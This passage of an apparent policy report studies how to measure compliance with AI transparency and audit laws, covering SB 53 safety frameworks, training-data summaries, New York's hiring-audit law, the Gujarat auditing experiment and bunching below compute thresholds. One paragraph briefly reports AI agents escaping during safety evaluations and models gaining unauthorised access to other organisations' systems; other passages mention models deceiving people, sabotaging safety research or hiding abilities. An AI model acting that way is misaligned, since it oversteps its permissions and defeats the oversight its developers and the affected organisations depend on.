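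Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and lost 2, 6, 14 and 29 points respectively, so the switch back to researchers' searches can't explain their losses, though the stricter indicators might. Changes in scoring can't explain why a developer stops disclosing a particular fact, so such cases are better evidence of a real decline. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

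Companies wrote their 2025 reports in May and June, before the EU duties began and Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The 2025 edition can therefore serve as a baseline for both laws if researchers score later models on the same indicators.

### Safety frameworks and SB 53

For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu collected every version he could retrieve of twelve developers' public frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, after AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul and almost a year before SB 53 took effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that nine of twelve such policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve had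 some mechanism for accountability.

The transparency reports that SB 53 requires for new models were also familiar. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers that already disclosed the required information in the "system cards" they release with their models would comply without doing anything new. Ziosi writes that as California implements the law, it still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be.

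The law prompted some new documents. Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, and xAI replaced its risk policy with a "frontier artificial intelligence framework" on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. Publication alone does not show whether these documents contained information that was new to the public.

Zhu's study comes closest to a before-and-after test. He traced each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and noted every material change, such as a looser threshold or a "must" that became a "may". He then checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64% of material changes, a reader could not. The developers' accounts covered about half of these only as part of a general theme and omitted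 the rest (30% of all material changes).

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the three revisions Zhu traced from before that date, readers could not identify 60% of the changes from the developer's account. In the five revisions after it, they could not identify 67%. With so few revisions, the increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. This may be partly because of the law's wording, since a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed.

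These percentages depend on fine judgements. AI models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. A round of re-coding cut the share of changes with no mention from 53% to 30%, though it lowered the other figure only from 67% to 64%. Zhu also found that developers were less likely to identify a weakened commitment than a strengthened one, but this difference almost disappears if mentioning the general theme counts as identifying the change.

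xAI published no account of any of its revisions that Zhu could find, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. If SB 53 covers xAI and no justification exists anywhere, that would be a violation. An outsider can't be sure of either condition, but the attorney general could find out by asking.

Some of what developers produce under SB 53 never becomes public. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can count the redactions and sort them by type, but can't judge whether they were justified. Companies also send the state regular reports on risks from models they use internally. These reports are confidential, so comparing public documents won't reveal what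 they contain.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic has had a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk that an AI system sabotages its developers' work or escapes their control. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes much of the new framework as an evolution of practices the company had followed for years. It also says the older policy will stay voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

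In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the voluntary policy with version 3.0. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 added something new. One relocated commitment covered security audits. Version 2.2 called for a sampling-based audit of the company's security controls and periodic independent testing by well-known experts in breaking into systems. Version 3.0 has no such passage, but the compliance framework has a shorter one, which says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

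Anthropic moved an old promise from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework, where it has legal force but is worded less specifically. A researcher would record this as a deletion if they read only the policy, or as a new commitment if they read only the framework. Any study of SB 53 therefore has to follow commitments between documents. The same problem arises with OpenAI, which added a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

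Version 3.0 came out eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but that doesn't mean the law caused the loosening. Anthropic said it wanted commitments a single company could realistically keep, alongside recommendations for the whole industry. Its October 2024 revision, which predates SB 53, leaned the same way, with 47 of 57 changes to existing commitments weakening, removing or relocating them.

Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Its own record since then is mixed. It has published a "redline", a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. No other developer in Zhu's collection has published any redlines. Its compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the first three were no longer on the company's site when Zhu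 collected the documents, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, its framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

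OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had not found that ability in this model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

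The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Later that month, Hu, Dastin and Cherney (2026) reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* that the office was building up its capacity to oversee AI.

The episode shows that outsiders can now base a legal complaint on a developer's published statements. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 changed developers' behaviour, since OpenAI released the model anyway.

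Much of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 also can't be attributed to the law. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, notes that SB 53's reporting duty excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that models at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, in incidents the law didn't cover. A count of publicly known incidents before and after January 2026 would probably show a rise, but SB 53 did not require companies to report these incidents.

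### Training-data summaries

Training data is a better place to look for an effect, because the leading developers had disclosed so little about it. In the 2025 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for information about the resources used to build their models, including data.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared two early summaries that developers published under California's AB 2013. OpenAI's was short and touched on each of the law's 12 categories of information, while Anthropic's went through them item by item with more explanation. Neither named a specific dataset. AB 2013 seems to have changed what both companies disclosed, since they probably would not have written these documents without it. But the documents would add few points to the companies' scores in the index, where many of the data indicators require a developer to disclose its five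 largest sources of a given type.

xAI went to federal court to block AB 2013. As Sokhansanj explains in a commentary on the case, the company argued that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) summarises the attorney general's answer, which was that the law requires only factual and commercial information and no trade secrets. The case was on appeal by July 2026. If the state is right, developers may be able to keep the names of their datasets secret and still comply, in which case even a 100% compliance rate could bring little new information.

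The EU AI Act also requires a public summary of training content. Like the Act's duties for the largest models, this duty began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could fine anyone. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, reported that four months after the duty began, there were no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any.

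*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reports that 39 summaries had been found by 7 August 2026, five days after fines became possible, including some from all three companies. The duty was a year old by then, so the prospect of a fine is a plausible reason for the change. Bad press in the spring and the work developers had already done for AB 2013 may also have contributed. A study that compared only the months just before and just after August 2025 would have concluded that the duty had no effect on these companies.

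According to AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the number of published summaries had reached 80 by early December, but the number missing had grown from 20 to 46. The share of listed models with a summary fell from 66% to 63%. These shares are rough because the EU keeps no register of summaries and AIAL calls its list of missing ones preliminary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not have needed its own if it is a close derivative of Luna.

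AIAL also grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The highest grades went mostly to small developers and public projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got C or C+ for transparency, and between C and D+ for usefulness. In August no developer had listed the websites it collected data from, although the official template asks for them. Many named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they used. The AI Office, which enforces these duties for the Commission, is now investigating compliance.

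The template lets developers report the size of their datasets in broad bands. Maynard compared the summaries and found that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all report the top band for text, images, audio and video in their summaries for leading models. Even summaries that comply with the template therefore can't show which of the four companies used the most data.

### Comparing covered and exempt developers

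A fuller test of SB 53 would compare developers it covers with those it exempts, before and after January 2026. Researchers would use one checklist to score archived documents from before September 2025, when Newsom signed the law, and documents from the second half of 2026. Ideally, the scorers would not know which year a document came from.

The checklist should also include items SB 53 does not require. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, for example, but not their water use or organisation charts, which the 2025 index also covers. If a developer becomes more open about everything, SB 53 is probably not the main reason. Suppose researchers found the following changes in the percentage of items disclosed (the numbers are invented).

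| | Items SB 53 requires | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | +20 | +8 |
| Exempt developers | +10 | +6 |

Difference-in-differences on the required items alone would put the law's effect at 20 − 10 = 10 points. But covered developers also improved by two points more than exempt ones on items the law doesn't mention. Subtracting that general difference gives

(20 − 8) − (10 − 6) = 8 points.

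Real data would be much messier. Only six of the developers Zhu followed published revised frameworks between January and July 2026. The South Korean company Naver is the most likely of them to be outside SB 53, but one company is too few for a comparison group. Adding developers without a safety framework would bring in companies with different customers and motives. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, so it could gain at most five points, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle and had plenty of room to improve.

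The European duties are harder to separate from SB 53. They began five months earlier, and the EU's code of practice requires the developers that signed it to keep a safety framework, as SB 53 does. It may help that the EU's comparable disclosures go to regulators while SB 53's transparency reports go to the public, a difference Davis Wright Tremaine points out. If a developer wrote a framework for EU regulators in 2025 but published it only in January 2026, it probably wrote the framework because of the EU's requirements and published it because of SB 53.

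Exempt developers may also copy covered ones, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is. When AB 2013 took effect, Goodwin observed that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish and would probably model their own summaries on those. These developers were not exempt, since AB 2013 has no size threshold, but exempt developers could easily copy safety frameworks in the same way.

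### Whether liability makes disclosures thinner

SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise less, because it makes their frameworks enforceable and penalises misleading statements about compliance. A cautious lawyer might delete numbers, add "where appropriate" or leave promises out. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, a vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project fewer grounds for objecting.

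Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is also the minimum in the EU's code of practice. Microsoft seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise with the legal minimum, though apparently more for convenience than from fear of being sued. In its December 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In the June 2026 version, it replaced that number with a general criterion for acceptable risk.

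But developers were already loosening their frameworks before SB 53. In an update published a week before Newsom signed the law, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its definition of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. In the revisions Zhu traced, 78% of changes to existing commitments before January 2026 weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% afterwards. Developers added 52 commitments in the earlier revisions and 121 in the later ones, though Meta accounted for 57 of the 121. These totals don't suggest that frameworks have become thinner overall, but they don't measure how easy each commitment is to check.

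For training data, the liability that matters most comes from laws other than the disclosure rules. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally prefer breaking a transparency rule to exposing itself to copyright or privacy claims. A violation of AB 2013 could cost up to $2,500 under California's unfair-competition law, whereas Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion. AIAL noted in August that none of the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits appeared in the European summaries. It also graded the summaries from Adobe (B+) and Bria AI (A+), which market their image models as trained on licensed material, as more useful than those from OpenAI and Anthropic (D+). This is what one would expect if fear of copyright claims makes summaries vaguer, but trade secrecy could produce much the same pattern. It would be worth checking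 whether developers reveal more after they settle their lawsuits.

Researchers could look for the same effect in safety frameworks by counting the promises that an outsider could catch a developer breaking, such as those with a number, a date or a named test. If liability is the cause, such promises should become rarer in the documents that SB 53 makes enforceable but not in the same developers' voluntary policies. Researchers can make this comparison with Anthropic's two documents, and perhaps with OpenAI's. Drafts from before and after legal review would be better evidence, but probably only a regulator or a court could obtain them.

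Liability also gives developers a reason to publish accurate information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 creates a written record that regulators can use against them if their claims prove false. The statute also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake should not lead to a penalty.

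Both effects could happen together. For example, developers might go from publishing 100 specific claims, of which 70 are true, to publishing 60, of which 57 are true. The public would lose 13 true claims and 27 false ones. A reader who could not tell true claims from false ones may well be better off, because each claim would be 95% likely to be true instead of 70%. A count of specific claims would show only the fall from 100 to 60.

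Measuring the accuracy of disclosures requires someone who can compare a developer's claims with what happens inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of this kind to cover several companies.

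## Checks by officials who can see company records

METR could assess the internal models of four AI companies because the companies agreed to it. Officials with legal powers don't need that agreement. They can typically demand documents, question staff under oath and inspect systems. Some laws, such as SB 53, require companies to send officials reports that the public never sees. California could also ask developers for the full text of redacted documents.

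Officials with access to company records could determine whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers an employer, which would end null compliance for that employer. An investigator can ask which software the employer uses and how much weight it gives the software's score, and can request any audit that the employer paid for but never posted. The employer may lie, but lying under oath is itself an offence, so sworn answers deserve more trust than the emails in which 23 employers told Consumer Reports that the law did not apply to them.

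### The state audit of Local Law 144

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit examined the department rather than employers. Timko and Schmidt describe its methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) State auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and rechecked the department's own review of 32 companies.

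The agency had found one problem at those 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods they used, and how companies had posted the results. This count doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because one company may account for several of the problems and nobody has confirmed that they are violations.

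The gap between one and 17 is better evidence about the agency. Its staff had not used their own "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. If the state auditors had not repeated the work, the official record would have shown one problem in 32 companies, which a reader might have taken for near-perfect compliance.

All 32 companies had already published an audit. Their names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, the institutions behind the two outside counts of posted audits. The agency was therefore re-reading documents that anyone could read, and its review covered none of the employers that had posted no audit, which were 95% of those in the Cornell count. The state auditors instead searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that sold or used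 hiring software and might be subject to the law. The agency had not followed up leads of this kind.

### Why few complaints do not show compliance

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received hardly any. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. This may be partly because complaints didn't get through. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls never reached the agency, and hotline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

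The same blog post reports that three of 12 test calls got through. With so few calls, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. If both recorded complaints came by telephone, they would imply between four and 36 attempts, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million people. Lost calls can't fully explain the low number of complaints, so most applicants with grounds for a complaint probably never tried to make one.

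Before an agency records a complaint, a rejected applicant has to suspect that software played a part, know that a law exists, decide that complaining is worth the trouble and reach the right office. In an example with invented numbers, employers that break the law reject 100,000 applicants. If 2% of them suspect the software, 2,000 remain. If 4% of those know about the law, 80 remain, and if 10% of those complain, there are eight complaints. If 25% of the complaints reach the right office, the agency records two.

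The number of complaints can rise when compliance improves. An employer that doesn't notify applicants about a scoring tool also hides the violation from the people who might report it. If more employers sent the notices, more applicants would know that a tool had scored them and might complain.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the agency never checked whether its hotline and other channels were picking up complaints about hiring software. The agency responded to the audit by saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had done little that could have revealed any.

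### What the city has done since

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office's expertise, and interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Citing limited resources, it rejected all or part of the recommendations to study why complaints were so rare, set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, and fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found. These steps were the most likely to show how many employers break the law.

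The agency has since gained new leadership and a promise of more staff. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes tougher enforcement under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May 2026 the mayor's office pledged 180 more posts over three years, according to Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026). These changes apply to the whole agency, which also handles many other consumer and labour laws. In August the Washington Legal Foundation still said that enforcement of Local Law 144 could become stricter if the agency carried out the recommendations.

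The city's record on another AI audit, which covered the tools its own agencies use, gives some reason for doubt. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out recommendations the state made in 2023.

City lawmakers are also considering a bill that would give people who report violations of city AI rules 25% of any money the city recovers, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. If it passes, complaints will probably increase even if employers' behavior doesn't change, so complaint counts from before and after the law would not be comparable.

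### Random inspection

Tax authorities have a similar problem, since people who hide income don't identify themselves. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates evasion partly by auditing a random sample of tax returns, including many that look honest. Because the sample is random, the rate of evasion auditors find in it is a fair estimate of the rate they would find if they examined every return.

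Most inspectors go where they expect trouble. This is a sensible way to catch offenders, but it exaggerates how common violations are. Suppose 100 of a city's 1,000 employers look suspicious. Inspectors visit 50 of these and find violations at 30, or 60%. They also visit 50 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find violations at five, or 10%. Simply adding the results gives 35 violators in 100 visits. But the first 50 visits represent 100 employers and the other 50 represent 900, so the estimate for the whole city is

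(100 × 0.60 + 900 × 0.10) ÷ 1,000 = 15%.

An agency can therefore spend half its effort on the likeliest offenders and still measure compliance without bias, as long as it selects at random within each group and knows how large the groups are. If the inspectors had checked only the likeliest offenders, they would have reported a violation rate of 60%. That rate might also rise from year to year just because they had become better at spotting offenders.

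Selection can also bias a rate downwards. The 32 companies in New York had all published an audit, and employers that do so are probably more conscientious than those that post nothing.

New York City could estimate the compliance rate, which outside researchers could not, by using its official powers on a random sample of employers. Suppose the city drew 200 employers with New York jobs and required each to state under oath which software it used and how it weighed the scores. If 40 turned out to use covered tools, and ten of those had posted an audit, the compliance rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 41%. This interval is wide, but far narrower than the range left open by the outside count. SB 53 covers so few developers that California could examine them all.

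### What two inspections reveal about a third group of violations

Inspectors miss things, so even a random sample gives only the rate of violations that they notice. A second, independent inspection of the same companies can help estimate the rest. If the second team finds half of the violations that the first team found, it probably finds about half of all violations. In general,

estimated total = (found by first team × found by second team) ÷ found by both.

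Suppose the first team finds 20 violations and the second 15, with ten in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 different violations, so they probably missed about five. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them are in the next.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, define violations the same way and make no false accusations. It also assumes that all violations are about equally easy to find. But an employer that conceals a hiring tool may fool both teams. Both teams then find mostly the same easy cases, and the formula underestimates how many violations they both missed.

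New York's two reviews don't meet these conditions. The state auditors were checking the agency's work, so they did not start afresh, and they seem to have applied stricter criteria. If the agency's single finding was among their 17, the formula would give 1 × 17 ÷ 1 = 17, which implies that the state auditors missed nothing, but an overlap of one case is far too small to support that conclusion.

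### The Gujarat experiment

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors who test their software, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested changes to this kind of arrangement with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the courts had required highly polluting plants to commission yearly environmental audits since 1996.

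As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules:

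- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to pay for the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

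Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once also reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so a study that measured only legal compliance would have missed most of the benefit.

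Official compliance figures would have been even more misleading. In the audits that plants submitted, 83% of readings showed compliance under the old rules, and the share was 15 percentage points lower under the new rules. Auditors had become more honest and the plants cleaner, but anyone who relied on those audits would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this evidence does not come from random assignment. The reform also had no effect on plants that avoided audits altogether. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report, some saying the rule did not apply to them.

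### Audits that AI companies pay for

Few of the conditions in Gujarat hold for AI audits. Local Law 144 is the clearest comparison, because it requires an outside auditor.

| | Gujarat, new rules | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The employer |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The employer |
| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The employer, which posts a summary |
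| Repeat tests | A random 20% of readings | None as a matter of routine |
| Official response to a bad result | Possible fine, closure or loss of electricity | None required |

The easiest of these differences for the city to change is who receives the report. If auditors had to file every report with the agency, as auditors in Gujarat did even under the old system, an employer could no longer keep a bad result to itself. Repeat tests would also be feasible, because a bias audit is mostly arithmetic on records of past applicants, and a second auditor with the same records should get the same answer. Repeat tests would catch invented figures, but not an auditor who had chosen flattering data within the rules.

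Repeating a test is harder when checking the safety of a general-purpose model than when measuring pollution. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, but experts often disagree about which tests of a model matter and what counts as passing. The developer may also have changed the model since the first test.

Honest audits might change less in New York than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. In New York, the worst consequence of a bad result may be bad publicity or a discrimination lawsuit, and neither is certain. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

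### How often governments require outside evaluation

Most AI rules outside the United States and China don't call for an independent auditor. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 19 countries and the European Union. They found 136 provisions about testing general-purpose AI or checking claims about it. Ninety (66%) provide for self-assessment, and 30 (22%) allow for an independent third party. Some provisions are in both counts.

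Only six of the 136 provisions (4%) are in binding law, and only two of those six, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, place a duty on the company that built the model. Even the EU's rules do not require third-party testing. Most of the provisions that call for a test do not specify what result would count as a failure.

Officials often don't receive the results either. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority. So in most of these jurisdictions, a regulator who wanted to see an assessment would have to learn that it existed and find a legal basis for requesting it.

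Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the most advanced models, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only those that companies choose to submit. New York's agency, by contrast, can fine employers but has little technical expertise of its own.

These counts describe what the documents require, and practice may be better or worse. One provision can matter more than 50 others. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order. The count of bodies with enforcement powers also leaves out whether they have enough staff to use them. New York's agency gave a lack of staff as its reason for waiting for complaints.

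## Looking for developers who stay below a compute threshold

Regulators mostly check the companies that a rule covers. A developer that trains a model with slightly less compute than the threshold isn't covered and breaks no law. But if it chose that amount to avoid the rule's requirements, the rule has changed its behaviour without achieving what lawmakers wanted.

The thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California can also fail to cover the models they were meant for even when nobody tries to avoid them. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a model below the threshold may eventually have all the capabilities that worried lawmakers. Regulators can respond to avoidance by checking developers' reports more strictly, but if technical progress is the cause, lawmakers need a new threshold or a different measure.

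A fall in training compute doesn't by itself show that developers are avoiding a threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, points out that compute is a cost, so developers try to use less of it even without a law. But a developer that only wants to save money has no particular reason to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25. Avoiding the EU's duties, which apply above 10^25 FLOP, would be a reason, so avoidance should leave an unusual cluster of models just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching.

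### How a bunching test works

Economists developed the test to study taxes, since people's reported incomes sometimes cluster at the point where a higher rate begins. For AI models it would have four steps:

1. Plot the models by the logarithm of their training compute, so that each doubling takes up the same width on the chart.
2. Divide the chart into bands of equal width and count the models in each.
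3. Set aside the bands next to the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the others.
4. Use the curve to predict how many models would lie just below the threshold without the rule, and subtract that number from the actual count.

Suppose the curve predicts six models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and researchers find nine. The excess is three models, or 50%. If models arrive independently, their number should vary from sample to sample according to the Poisson distribution, and the probability of nine or more when the average is six is

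1 − (e^−6 × 6^0 ÷ 0! + e^−6 × 6^1 ÷ 1! + … + e^−6 × 6^8 ÷ 8!) ≈ 0.15.

Chance alone would therefore produce nine or more models about 15% of the time, so finding nine would not show that anyone avoided the threshold. Researchers would need to find at least 11 to meet the usual 5% standard. Even if the rule raised the average from six to nine, they would find 11 or more only about 29% of the time, so finding fewer would be weak evidence that no one avoided the threshold. With ten times as many models, a 50% excess would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

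It is hard to predict how many models to expect because the whole distribution of training compute is shifting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was among the largest in the world. In Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 times as much. Researchers should therefore fit each year's distribution separately, or measure each model's compute relative to that of the largest model of its year.

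Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found it unclear whether any standard distribution fits past training compute, but they found a fairly steady pattern in how developers divide compute among models of different sizes. Each tenfold band of model size received about 8 to 12.6 times as much total compute as the band below it. Since each model in the higher band also needs ten times as much compute, that band should contain about 0.8 to 1.26 times as many models. Two narrow bands, one just below a threshold and one just above it, should therefore contain nearly equal numbers of models.

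### Checking whether the rule caused the cluster

If developers shrank their models to avoid the threshold, there should be fewer models just above it than the curve predicts. Suppose the curve also predicts six models in the next band up, and researchers find only three. Nine of the 12 models near the threshold would then be below it, instead of the expected half. By chance, nine or more would fall below it about 7% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the count below the threshold alone, but it is still not conclusive.

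Researchers should run the same test at compute levels that no rule uses as a threshold. A similar cluster just below 10^24 FLOP would suggest that something other than the law causes clusters, such as a preference for round numbers. They should avoid 10^23 because, as Epoch AI notes, some regulatory frameworks use it. They should also choose the bands before looking at the data. If they checked four separate bands, each with six models expected, they would have nearly an even chance of finding nine or more in at least one by chance.

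Models trained before a threshold existed provide another check, because their developers could not have been trying to stay below it. Only a handful of models had been trained near 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, when EU negotiators reached their final agreement. The 10^26 threshold has no earlier period to use. A US executive order, since revoked, adopted it in October 2023, and the first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed it, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

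Changing the threshold would provide a better test. If the EU raised it to 10^26, a cluster just below 10^25 that was caused by the rule should gradually disappear. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

### Undisclosed compute and estimation error

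Most of the figures in such a test would be estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains two main ways to make them. Researchers can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, typically 30–50%. Or they can count operations, which for a language model comes to roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold. Developers choose both numbers in advance, so they can control their training compute quite precisely. Outsiders who know neither number cannot measure it nearly as well.

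Epoch AI's most reliable category of compute estimates has a 90% interval of threefold in either direction. The interval is tenfold for the next category and about 31-fold for the least certain. Even the threefold interval could hide a real cluster of developers just below the threshold. If nine developers each used exactly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, on average only three or four of their estimates would fall between 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the 10^25 threshold. About three would fall above the threshold, and two would fall below 5 × 10^24.

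When developers reveal too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When it checked this approach on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

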